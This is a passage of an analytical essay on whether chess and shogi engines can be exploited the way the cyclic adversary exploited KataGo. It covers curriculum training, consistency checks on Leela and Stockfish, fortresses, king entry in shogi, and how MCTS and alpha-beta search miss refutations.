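The researchers then added a curriculum. They first trained the adversary against AlphaZero with one visit per move, then continued training it against the same victim with 10 visits, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. According to the paper, this brought the results to "around 90%".

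Wang and colleagues cite a lower figure for the same experiment. They read the paper's graph as showing a 90 percent win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 visits. The paper's text gives 90 percent without specifying a search setting, though readers would naturally assume 800 visits, since that was the last stage of the curriculum and the setting in the earlier attacks. For 800 visits, 65 percent is the safer figure to quote because Wang and colleagues give a separate number for each setting. With either figure, the adversary went from losing most of its games to winning most of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional, so the curriculum worked against a victim that was far better at Go than the chess agent was at chess.

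The main reason not to read much into the chess failure is that neither version of the paper reports a chess attack that used a curriculum, which addresses the lack of signal. An adversary that could already beat the 50,000-step checkpoint could have trained against a slightly later one, then another, much as the KataGo attack moved through eleven checkpoints before it increased the victim's search.

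It might not have worked. The adversary may have beaten the early checkpoint only by punishing crude blunders, which would not help much against a victim that no longer made them. It might also have become a decent ordinary chess player without finding any blind spot.

The length of the training run matters too. In a comment under the post on the KataGo attack, Gleave recalls that after patching the passing mistake, the team doubted its method could beat the stronger victim. They considered cancelling the training run but let it continue, mainly because they had idle GPUs. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped. Until then, the run would have looked much like an attack on an engine with no weakness to find.

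### What an attack on a current engine would need

Stockfish and the NNUE shogi engines have no policy network, so an attacker has to query the engine itself while searching or train a network to imitate it. Timbers and colleagues point out that poor predictions of the victim's moves weaken the adversary, but the adversary's results against the real engine still set a valid lower bound on exploitability.

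Querying the engine is simple but slow. Suppose Stockfish gets a tenth of a second per move and the adversary uses 600 visits. For each move, the adversary's search may need Stockfish's reply in up to 600 positions, which takes up to a minute. A game in which the adversary makes 60 moves would then take an hour. A million such games, about as many as the cyclic adversary needed for training, would occupy 1,000 processor cores for about six weeks. That is expensive but feasible for a well-funded group, and giving Stockfish less time per move would reduce the computing time proportionally.

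The replies might not be exact even then. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) lists transposition tables, which store the results of earlier searches for reuse, among the standard parts of engines like Stockfish. An engine in the middle of a game may therefore choose a different move than a fresh copy would in the same position. An attacker could clear the table before every move, but would then be testing a slightly different engine from the one people use.

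An imitation network would be much faster, and the attacker could generate as many of the engine's games as needed to train it. The KataGo result is encouraging because the cyclic adversary modelled KataGo as playing without search, yet nearly always beat it at 4,096 visits, possibly because search did little to change KataGo's evaluation of rings. In chess, a network without search will miss short tactical sequences that Stockfish finds immediately, so the adversary may plan traps that work only against the imitation. The adversary's value network would gradually learn that such traps fail, because the training games are played against the real engine. Wang and colleagues mention a learned model of the victim that takes little compute as a direction for future work on engines that search heavily.

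KataGo's extra training targets also helped the Go adversary learn from games it lost, and not all of them carry over to chess and shogi. The adversary's network could still learn to predict the opponent's next move, but not which player will own each point on the board, because a game that ends in checkmate has no final count. To learn from a loss, it could instead predict how much material each side will have ten moves later, or how the victim will evaluate the position by then. KataGo uses its extra predictions only to speed up training, not to choose moves, so predicting material needn't push a chess adversary towards winning it for its own sake.

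An attacker could avoid the worst of the problem by starting from a network that already plays reasonable chess. This would not break the rule against copying the victim's weights, but the adversary might explore less for weaknesses and become a stronger ordinary player instead. A compromise is to start from the weights of an earlier adversary, though chess does not yet have a successful one. In a later paper on Go, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an adversary trained this way won 91 percent of its games with 6 percent as much computation as its victim's training had used.

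Leela's project keeps an archive of networks from its training history, which would supply a curriculum like KataGo's. Stockfish's skill setting would make a bad curriculum because at low levels the engine chooses inferior moves on purpose, so the adversary would learn to punish mistakes that the full engine doesn't make. Limiting the number of positions Stockfish may search keeps its evaluation the same at every stage, which is closer to the DeepMind curriculum, where only the victim's visits changed.

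An engine playing from an opening book, which is a store of prepared moves, doesn't use its evaluation, so the adversary can't exploit an evaluation error at that stage. The attacker could turn the book off, or let the adversary learn to leave it early with an unusual move. Without a book, an engine that always plays the same move in the same position is open to the trivial exploit described earlier, in which the opponent memorises a single winning game, so a thousand wins might all be the same game.

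Researchers could guard against this by starting games from many different openings, including some the adversary never saw in training, and playing each one twice with colours reversed. They should also count how many of the winning games are different, and test the adversary against weaker opponents. An adversary that also beats every opponent weaker than Stockfish may simply be a strong chess engine.

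### Later work

A limited search in English and Japanese found no trained adversary against Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish, dlshogi or YaneuraOu from 2023 to 2026. One may still exist, and researchers may not have published failed attacks. AlphaZero-style programs may be exploitable in Connect Four as well as Go. A reader of Gleave and colleagues' post mentions a small 2018 project that found a way to exploit AlphaZero in Connect Four, but gives no details.

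The closest later work in chess produces positions instead of an opponent. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to generate puzzles, some of which it describes as adversarial to chess engines. Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line in these positions, probably because there are so many pieces on the board and therefore many lines to consider. Like the artificial Go position that Dennis built to confuse KataGo, the difficult positions are set up in advance. An adversary would have to reach such a position in a game against Stockfish, and would then benefit only if Stockfish ran out of time before finding the best line.

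## Positions that chess and shogi engines misjudge

Researchers can look for blind spots without training an adversary, by giving an engine positions and checking its evaluations. Precomputed tables give the exact result of any chess position with at most seven pieces, but for positions with more pieces there is usually nothing more reliable than the engine to check against. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) therefore compares an engine's evaluations of two positions that must be worth the same. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, even if it is unclear which.

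### Two evaluations of the same position

Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, and they used four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- If White and Black swap their entire set-ups and the turn to move, each side inherits the other's chances.
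- Playing the move that the engine recommends should leave its evaluation roughly where it was.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win), so a difference of 0.5 equals a quarter of a point in expected score. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, roughly equivalent to 400 visits. The researchers tested three of the rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Rotations and reflections required positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so for these the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side.

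| Rule | Difference above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent nearly all the time, but the exceptions can be large. The 0.09 percent in the first row is about 180 positions, and the 0.01 percent for forced moves is about 40. The first row looks worst partly because Fluri and colleagues tried several rotations and reflections of each position and kept the largest difference. Leela probably does so well on swapped colours because its network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, which makes the two inputs almost the same.

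One failure comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela estimates Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommends moving a rook to e8. That move lets White force checkmate. When the researchers played it and had Leela search again with White to move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero. Starting the search one move later corrected the estimate, so the error was presumably a failure of search. In the first search, 400 nodes had to cover all of Black's options, and too few went to White's reply.

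More search reduces such failures. With a single node, meaning no search, 3.2 percent of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. With 100 nodes, the figure was 0.07 percent. Progress was slower after that. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. Each doubling of the search removed a little under half of the differences above 0.25.

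Fluri and colleagues call this decline slow, which is true for small differences. Large differences, which would matter more to an attacker, became very rare. At 1,600 nodes, none of the 400,000 recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.75. Leela searches far more nodes than that in serious games.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then exchanged pieces between pairs of these positions, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Against Leela at 1,600 nodes, 0.09 percent of the positions it tried gave a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01 percent of random positions. The paper's statement that adversarial search finds up to nine times more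 failures is based on these figures. The ratio is rough, since 0.01 percent of the 50,000 positions in each search is only about five, and two further runs of the algorithm gave 0.2 and 0.08 percent. Even so, a low failure rate on ordinary positions is a poor guide to what a determined search would find.

These results describe Leela as it was in 2023. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a newer type of network makes Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network it previously used in tournaments. A player who is 100 Elo points stronger than an opponent scores about 64 percent against them. The newer networks may also be more consistent, but stronger engines aren't always more consistent, so this would need a new test.

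### Why Stockfish contradicts itself

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, giving it 81,000 nodes per position because that made it about as strong as Leela with 400. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 1.8 percent of rotated or reflected positions, 1.1 percent of recommended moves, 0.9 percent of colour swaps and 0.8 percent of forced moves. All four rates are many times higher than Leela's.

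But the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Stockfish reports evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted them to Leela's scale using Stockfish's formula for winning chances. Leela gives a 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's formula reaches those values as soon as the advantage is large enough, so the same disagreement produces a bigger number for Stockfish.

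A comparison within Stockfish is more reliable. Version 15.1 could still use an older, handwritten evaluation function in place of its neural network. With that function, it needed 4.1 million nodes to match Leela and was more consistent than the neural-network version. When the researchers limited it to 81,000 nodes, it was about as inconsistent as the neural-network version or worse, and its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 6.9 percent of rotated or reflected positions. They take this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation.

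Software engineers had separately developed similar checks. In metamorphic testing, a tester who can't tell whether a program's output is correct checks whether its outputs for related inputs are consistent. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 this way on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from every expected relation they tried. For example, they expected that replacing a piece with a better one would never make its owner's position worse.

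*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those results and showed how much they depended on the set-up. The original study had Stockfish search only 10 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and many of its positions were random arrangements or checkmate puzzles. At that depth, about 10 percent of all positions failed the colour-swap test even under the most lenient threshold, which ignored differences of up to a full pawn, but the figure was closer to 1 percent for positions from real games. In 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, searched to 20 plies, reflecting the board almost never changed the evaluation by more than 0.3 pawns.

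Martin and colleagues also found that the main cause of these differences is the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves when it begins searching a position. That order affects which lines it cuts off and the information it gathers during the search, and reflecting the board changes it. They modified Stockfish to list the moves in matching order for both versions of a position. At 10 plies, this removed the difference in 95 percent of random positions and 64 percent of positions from Lichess. At 20 plies, it seldom removed the difference completely, but it made about half of the differences small.

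The paper concludes that this is "a feature, not a bug", since enforcing a consistent order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is reasonable for the developers, and errors of this kind would be hard for an attacker to use anyway. They depend on an arbitrary detail of the program, so a slightly different position may not share them, and they can appear or disappear as the search gets deeper. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns at 20 plies, but 2.17 pawns when the colours were swapped. From 25 plies on, the two evaluations roughly agreed. The researchers let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one the disagreement disappeared beyond some depth.

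None of these tests is good at finding the kind of weakness that the cyclic attack uses, because a consistent error passes all of them. If an engine overrates a position and its mirror image by the same amount, the two evaluations agree and both are wrong. KataGo presumably misjudges a ring of stones whichever way round the board is. Finding a systematic error requires outside knowledge of the right answer, and in chess the best-known source of such knowledge is the fortress.

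### Fortresses and locked positions

In a fortress, the side with less material can't make progress but can't lose either, because the stronger side has no way in. A human can often see this by checking each route the attacking pieces might take. This is harder for an engine, because its evaluation favors the side with extra pieces and its search finds only similar positions that are evaluated the same way. The game is a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, often deeper than the engine searches.

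Chess engines have had this weakness since the earliest programs. A history of engines on the Leela Chess Zero (2018) project's blog describes early programs as hopeless in fortresses and aimless in closed positions, where pawns block most of the board. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives a position in which White is far behind in material and can draw only by giving up more. White plays the bishop to a4 with check, and Black's king takes it. White then gives check with pawn moves to b3, c4, d5 and e6 in turn, and finally plays a pawn to f5. The pawns now block the entire board, so Black's extra pieces can't get through. People can find this idea, but ChessBase reports that computers choose a different first move and lose.

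Composed positions can exaggerate the problem, though. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which tested teams of AlphaZero players on difficult positions, describes how Stockfish handles variations of a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. Stockfish handled some of the locked positions correctly, apparently because there were few lines to calculate. It failed to identify another as a draw, and the paper suggests that engines misjudge positions once the difference in material is large enough. In that position, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against four pawns, but Black's own pawns shut in the queen and both rooks. Black also has nine pawns, one more than a player can ever have, so the position could not occur in a legal game.

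Fortresses do arise in games between top engines. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes one from a match that Stockfish won against Leela in April 2025. Stockfish, playing White, had the attack and more material, and evaluated the position as almost certainly won. On move 47, Leela's queen captured on f5 and was recaptured by a pawn. Leela then put its bishop on f6, its king on f8 and a rook on e7, which left White's queen and rooks no square where they could enter Black's position. Stockfish moved them around for more than 30 moves, then gave up a rook on e5 to try to break through. Leela's remaining pieces covered every square the queen needed, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

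On Leela's scale, an evaluation near 1 for a drawn position is an error of nearly 1, far more than the consistency checks usually found. Stockfish made this error in a real game with the time control of a serious match. Such cases don't seem to be common. The blog post *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), which covers a 100-game match between the same engines, mentions one game that Stockfish evaluated as a win and Leela as nearly equal, and says such gaps have become "quite rare". It also mentions a fortress with a rook against a queen that Stockfish evaluated for a while as a win for itself.

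Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They credit changes to the search, including a method that adjusts the evaluation of a position when earlier searches showed that evaluations of similar positions were too high or too low. Their announcement gives no figures for fortresses, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness remains.

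The same release improved stalemate detection. Stalemate is another way for a losing player to draw. Stockfish extends its search at the end of each line until no captures are pending, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. Most alpha-beta engines don't check for stalemate in this last part of the search, according to a developer's note from April 2025 quoted in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025).

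Version 19, also from 2026, removed a different source of error, the second, smaller network that Stockfish had used alongside its main one since version 16.1. According to the Stockfish team, dropping it made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had done badly. The team also reports that it labelled hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. Stockfish may therefore inherit Leela's misjudgements.

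A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move. In a chess programming forum post, *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, Martan (2026) described a composed position that White can draw. Leela immediately found the correct first move, a king move, but didn't evaluate the position as a draw until its main line reached White's tenth move. A development version of Stockfish from March 2026 did so at the eighth. Either engine could have held the draw without evaluating the position as a draw at the start.

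### Kings that cross the board in shogi

Shogi also has fortresses of a sort, but king entry is the best candidate for a position that its engines misjudge. Most shogi pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that has reached the opponent's camp is very hard to checkmate. An engine that has learned to treat exposed kings as weak could easily misjudge such a position. If both kings enter, neither side may be able to win by checkmate, and the players may settle the game by counting pieces instead.

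The design of NNUE also suggests that shogi engines may misjudge king-entry positions, where a king is deep in enemy territory. Each king square has its own input entries, so the weights for these advanced squares improve only when the training data contain kings there, and ordinary games seldom produce them. This is an inference from the architecture, and there don't seem to be any published tests of current shogi engines on king-entry positions.

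The closest published measurement is by Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*. They compared programs that played on a public server in 2017 with strong human amateurs of about the same level. For every move from the 20th on, they used YaneuraOu to calculate how much the move worsened the player's position, on a scale where 100 points is roughly the value of a pawn. The programs lost an average of 59 points per move and the humans 71. On king moves, however, both groups lost an average of 48 points.

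That hints at a relative weakness in handling the king, but it is limited evidence about king entry. The programs did worse than humans with king moves in the opening and middlegame but clearly better in the endgame, when kings usually cross the board. The programs were also much weaker than today's engines. And because the study used YaneuraOu to identify bad moves, it could not have detected a mistake that YaneuraOu also makes.

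### From a misjudged position to an exploit

Go researchers were finding misjudged positions before anyone had a way to reach them in play. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits to check that the added stones did not change who was winning, then looked for additions that made the engine under attack choose a losing move.

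In one example, KataGo could kill a large group of white stones and win. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. The researchers also tested KataGo with 50 visits on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself. In 68 percent of the games, they found at least one position where two extra stones made KataGo choose a losing move. Each game offered hundreds of thousands of altered positions to try, so this rate doesn't mean that KataGo fails in most of them. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the added stones were meaningless.

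Wang and colleagues objected that such positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the most recent moves as input along with the board, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just wasted a move. The recent moves seem to be part of the problem. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's suggestions over two different orders of the same moves, the attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84 to 58 percent against KataGo playing without search.

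Lan and colleagues said they had no systematic way to guide an engine into the positions they found, and called this an open problem. The cyclic attack solved it for one class of positions, the rings.

The same objection applies to some of the chess results. Leela's highest failure rate was for random pawnless positions, and the genetic algorithm that found even more failures could move a piece to any empty square, replace one piece with another or change whose turn it was. An adversary can make only legal moves and doesn't control the victim's moves, so it may be unable to reach such positions. The forced-move and recommended-move failures are more relevant because they come from real games, although those games were between humans.

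Those failures are too rare to help an adversary much unless it can seek them out. Suppose Leela with 400 nodes made 50 moves per game and met them as often in its own games as it did in the master games. A recommended move would then change the evaluation by more than 0.5 in about one game in 70, and some of those moves would still be the best available. By comparison, the cyclic adversary beat KataGo in nearly every game.

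A similar attack in chess would need positions that the engine overrates for its own side, because an engine tends to avoid positions it underrates. KataGo builds rings because it evaluates them as safe. The error would also have to recur across many positions that share a recognisable feature, because an engine choosing among nearly equal moves could easily avoid any single position by chance. Rings come in many shapes and sizes, and KataGo misjudges enough of them that the adversary can adapt its plan during the game.

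Fortresses come closest to meeting these requirements. They form a class that people can describe, the engine playing the stronger side overrates its chances in them, and they occur in real games. But the drawn game from April 2025 was not an exploit, because Leela is one of the best engines in the world and the game alone doesn't show that Stockfish ever had a winning position. A better test would start from positions known to be won but in which a plausible move lets the defender build a fortress. Researchers could count how often the current version of Stockfish plays such a move and check whether it makes the same mistake in many fortresses of the same type. If it did, they could train an adversary to reach those positions from the start of a game.

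## How search hides or corrects a network's errors

An engine that misjudges a position loses the game as a result only if its search doesn't correct the error in time. Search corrects a network by playing out a bad move until the damage is obvious. But it can also hide an error, because an engine that mostly searches moves the network rates highly may never examine the reply that refutes them. MCTS and alpha-beta search divide their time among moves very differently, so they miss different errors.

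### How MCTS can overlook a refutation

On each visit, an MCTS engine walks down its tree from the current position. At every position along the way, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average of the value estimates collected after that move, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. *N* is the number of visits to the position so far, *n*(*a*) is the number of those that continued with *a*, and the constant *c* sets how much the engine explores. The adversary's search uses the same rule on its own turns, though the notation here is simpler. The second term gives each move a bonus that grows while the engine chooses other moves, so every legal move eventually gets a visit.

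That can take a long time. Suppose the engine is considering a blunder that only one reply refutes. The policy network gives this reply a prior of 0.001, and its value starts 0.1 below that of the reply the search rates best for the opponent. With *c* = 1.5, the bonus for the unvisited reply is 0.0015 × √*N*, which reaches 0.1 after roughly 4,400 visits, and only then does the search try the reply. If the reply's value starts 0.5 below, the search first tries it after roughly 111,000 visits.

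These figures ignore the favourite's own bonus. Including it would delay the first visit until *N* is about 6,300 in the first case and 113,000 in the second, if the favourite has a prior near 1 and gets all the other visits. *N* counts only the visits that reach the position after the blunder, so if the engine sends one visit in ten there, the whole search needs ten times as many visits.

A move without visits has no average value, so the engine assigns it a starting one. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo takes the current value of the position and subtracts a penalty, which grows as the search tries more of the moves with high priors. Leela Chess Zero does something similar. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) lists its default settings: the penalty is at most 0.33, and *c* starts at 1.745 and grows with the number of visits. With the full penalty,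 a reply with a prior of 0.001 would get its first visit after roughly 13,000 visits to the position. Leela also flattens the network's probabilities, so fewer moves have priors that low.

The first visit helps only if the value network's evaluation of the resulting position reflects the danger. If it doesn't, the reply looks as poor as before and the search returns to other moves. Even if it does, the engine's overall evaluation changes slowly, because *Q* is an average. After 4,400 visits with an average value of 0.8, it takes another 4,400 with an average of −0.8 to bring *Q* down to 0. And since the engine normally plays the move with the most visits, a better move still has to get more visits than the blunder.

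Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search corrects the policy network's mistakes in Leela. They used chess puzzles with one clearly winning line and read out the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved about 72 percent of the puzzles without any search.

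Search solved nearly all of them even with the network unchanged:

| Nodes searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela plays the winning move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

These errors were easy for the search to correct. The winning move had a median prior of about 0.16, so the search reached it quickly. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the value network rated the position after the winning move above the one after the policy network's preferred move. The researchers also kept only puzzles in which the network would find the rest of the line once the first move was played.

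The search's failures fit the same explanation. The researchers also ran the search that Leela uses in training, typically with about 860 visits per puzzle, and it missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of those, the value network evaluated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search spent few visits on it. An attacker therefore has little to gain from positions where only the policy network is wrong, and needs positions where the value network is wrong too, as KataGo's is about rings.

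### More search against the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues estimate that a search of 512 visits per move normally raises KataGo's rating by about 1,760 Elo points, from the level of a weak professional to more than 600 points above the best human player.

Search did far less against the cyclic adversary, whose win rate fell only from 97.3 to 72 percent when KataGo's visits rose about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million. This result may slightly understate the benefit of search, because the researchers ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken an engine for a given number of visits.

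The pass attack mostly stopped working with much less search. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search, its win rate fell from 88 percent at eight visits to 8 percent at 16. This is probably because a pass by each side ends the game, and the search scores a finished game by the rules instead of using the value network. Once the search reaches the adversary's pass, it scores the game as a loss for KataGo. Attacks on later, retrained versions of KataGo vary just as much in how well they withstand search. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, one wins 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but 4 percent at 4,096, while another still wins 56 percent at 65,536.

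The adversary's win rate may fall as the victim searches more, even if the victim still doesn't recognise the trap. Wang and colleagues point out that more search makes the victim's moves harder for the adversary to predict. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary won all its test games when it simulated the victim's search in full, but not when it assumed that the victim played without search. A victim that searches more also behaves less like the ones the adversary trained against, and it may build fewer rings.

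To avoid these problems, the team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it preferred a winning move. They did the same with six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

| KataGo's visits | Winning move found in the ten positions | Winning move found in the six short traps |
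|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo needed more than a million visits to solve the last of the six short traps, but it succeeded with 2.5 million. So search helps KataGo judge these positions, and poor predictions are not the only reason the adversary's win rate drops.

However, the adversary can adapt to deeper search. The ten positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The fully trained adversary sets traps that take more moves to play out. In a sample of 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins against a victim with less search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo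 had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The selection rule suggests how a search with a billion visits could miss a capture only eight moves ahead. With *c* = 1.5 and a gap of 0.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 gets only about 470 of a billion visits to a position. If the capture depends on a second move with an equally low prior, the search would need about 4,400 visits after the first move to try the second once. A sequence of two unlikely moves can therefore stay out of the tree, unless the value network's evaluation after the first move reflects the danger. This is only a possible explanation, and testing it would require checking the priors of the moves that KataGo missed.

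The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and larger searches may have hurt its play. This makes sense if its network has already learned to recognise the trap, which KataGo has to find by search. Wang and colleagues conclude that search alone makes an engine more robust but not fully robust. They doubt that more search could remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

### Alpha-beta search and its horizon

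Chess engines have greatly changed how they evaluate positions since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but their search has changed less. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes how Stockfish replaced its handwritten evaluation with a neural network, NNUE, but kept alpha-beta search.

Alpha-beta search skips only moves that can't change the result, so it doesn't need a policy network to suggest a reply. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full tree six plies deep ends in about 1.8 billion positions. If the engine always tries the best move first, alpha-beta search gives the same answer after evaluating about 86,000 of them. It therefore finds any refutation within those six plies, however strange the moves look.

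Another advantage is that the engine scores a move by the best play it has found for both sides. As soon as it finds a refutation, the blunder's score drops to the value of the position after the refutation. An MCTS engine averages over its visits, so the visits that follow the refutation must first outweigh thousands of earlier ones.

But a full search of this kind is still too slow to look 20 or more plies ahead, so modern engines take shortcuts that can change the result. They sort the legal moves by how promising they seem and search the later ones less deeply. If a move scores surprisingly well in the shallow search, the engine searches it again at full depth.

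Suppose an engine searches to 20 plies but reduces one quiet move by five. If the point of that move appears only after 18 plies, the engine will miss it until its normal depth reaches 23. If each extra ply doubles the search time, reaching that depth takes eight times as long as reaching 20. Several reduced moves in the same line can delay the discovery much further. An alpha-beta engine therefore needs extra depth to find a good move that looks unpromising, much as an MCTS engine needs extra visits to find one with a low prior.

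Another shortcut is null-move pruning, in which the engine pretends that the side to move passes. If that side would still be doing well enough that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine assumes a real move would be at least as good and searches no further. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move is worse than passing would be. Zugzwang is most common in chess endgames, so engines usually switch off null-move pruning when few pieces remain.

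Every alpha-beta search also has a horizon, the depth at which it stops and relies on the evaluation. The horizon effect occurs when an engine delays a loss past that depth and so fails to count it. Suppose an engine that searches ten plies finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the tenth. If it first gives up a pawn with a threat that the opponent must answer, it pushes the loss of the bishop back to the twelfth ply. The search stops before then, so the engine counts only the loss of the pawn, although it will lose both. Engines reduce the problem by continuing the search until no captures are pending, but this doesn't reveal a slow threat that starts with quiet moves. Human players used such threats to beat earlier chess engines.

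### Which errors each search catches

A chess engine with alpha-beta search would easily find a trap that plays out over eight plies. With 35 legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, it would have to evaluate about 3 million positions, which takes three seconds at a million positions per second. A typical shogi position has around 80 legal moves, so searching to the same depth would take about 80 seconds. A typical Go position has around 250, so the search would take more than two hours.

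Searching three plies would be manageable even in Go, at about 63,000 positions in the best case. KataGo needed more than 100,000 visits in four of the six positions where the capture was three moves away, and each visit requires a much larger network. Its trouble with these short traps therefore seems to come partly from how MCTS selects moves. However, the comparison makes alpha-beta search look better than it is, because a Go player can often delay a capture by making threats elsewhere. An alpha-beta engine could use such threats to push the capture past its search horizon, as the chess engine did with its bishop.

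In chess and shogi, many serious mistakes lose quickly, in ways that search can detect. Checkmate ends the game, so a search that reaches it doesn't need an evaluation to determine the result. Checks leave the defender few legal replies, which keeps the tree narrow enough to search deeply. Alpha-beta search is well suited to such lines. MCTS usually finds them too, but it can miss one when it searches little. With 400 nodes, for example, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a forced checkmate. Fluri and colleagues found that more search makes such errors rarer.

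A chess version of the cyclic attack would therefore need a much slower trap than the original. The victim would have to miss its last chance to escape while the damage was still beyond its search horizon, and every position it had evaluated by then would have to look safe. An attack on the king that builds up behind a locked pawn structure might work. A fortress might also work if the adversary is only trying to save a draw, because neither kind of search finds a position there whose evaluation reveals the mistake.

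Shogi may give an adversary more opportunities than chess does. It has more legal moves, so a full search is shallower, and a dropped piece can turn a quiet position into a mating attack. But drops also make attacks fast, and alpha-beta search tends to find fast attacks.

### Are alpha-beta engines harder to exploit?

Engines without a policy network are probably safer against short traps, because an opponent can't hide a quick refutation from them just by choosing moves that such a network would rate as unlikely. The lack of a policy network also makes their weaknesses harder to find, but it doesn't remove them.

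The main counterargument is that these engines gain search speed by using weaker evaluations. Shiba and Noda say that shogi engines use opening books to save time, reach favourable positions and compensate for inaccurate evaluation. If an adversary left the book early, the engine would have to rely on its evaluation without that help. If the evaluation is wrong about a whole class of positions, searching deeper only produces more positions of the same class.

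The pruning rules are fixed too. Stockfish and YaneuraOu are open source, so anyone can read which moves they search less deeply. An attacker doesn't have to understand the rules, because an adversary that trains against the engine will win more often when it finds a plan that the rules hide from the engine. The fully trained cyclic adversary learned to set deeper traps in much the same way. An adversary facing Stockfish could learn to prefer quiet moves whose purpose appears late, if it won often enough to learn.

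Shogi is the best game for comparing the two families in ordinary play, because both have won recent world championships. In the 2024 final, according to Takizawa's results, dlshogi and an NNUE program each scored 5.5 points from seven games, and the NNUE program won the title on a tiebreak despite having lost its game against dlshogi. That game lasted 254 moves and ended when dlshogi, with its king on the opponent's back rank, declared a win under the rules for kings that cross the board. NNUE networks seem most likely to go wrong when a king crosses the board, but one game can't establish that this program misjudged dlshogi's advancing king.

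These results suggest that fast search and accurate evaluation help about equally against strong opponents, though the entrants' hardware differed. They are weak evidence about exploitability, because strong shogi engines are designed to play well against all opponents and don't steer games toward positions that only one opponent misjudges.

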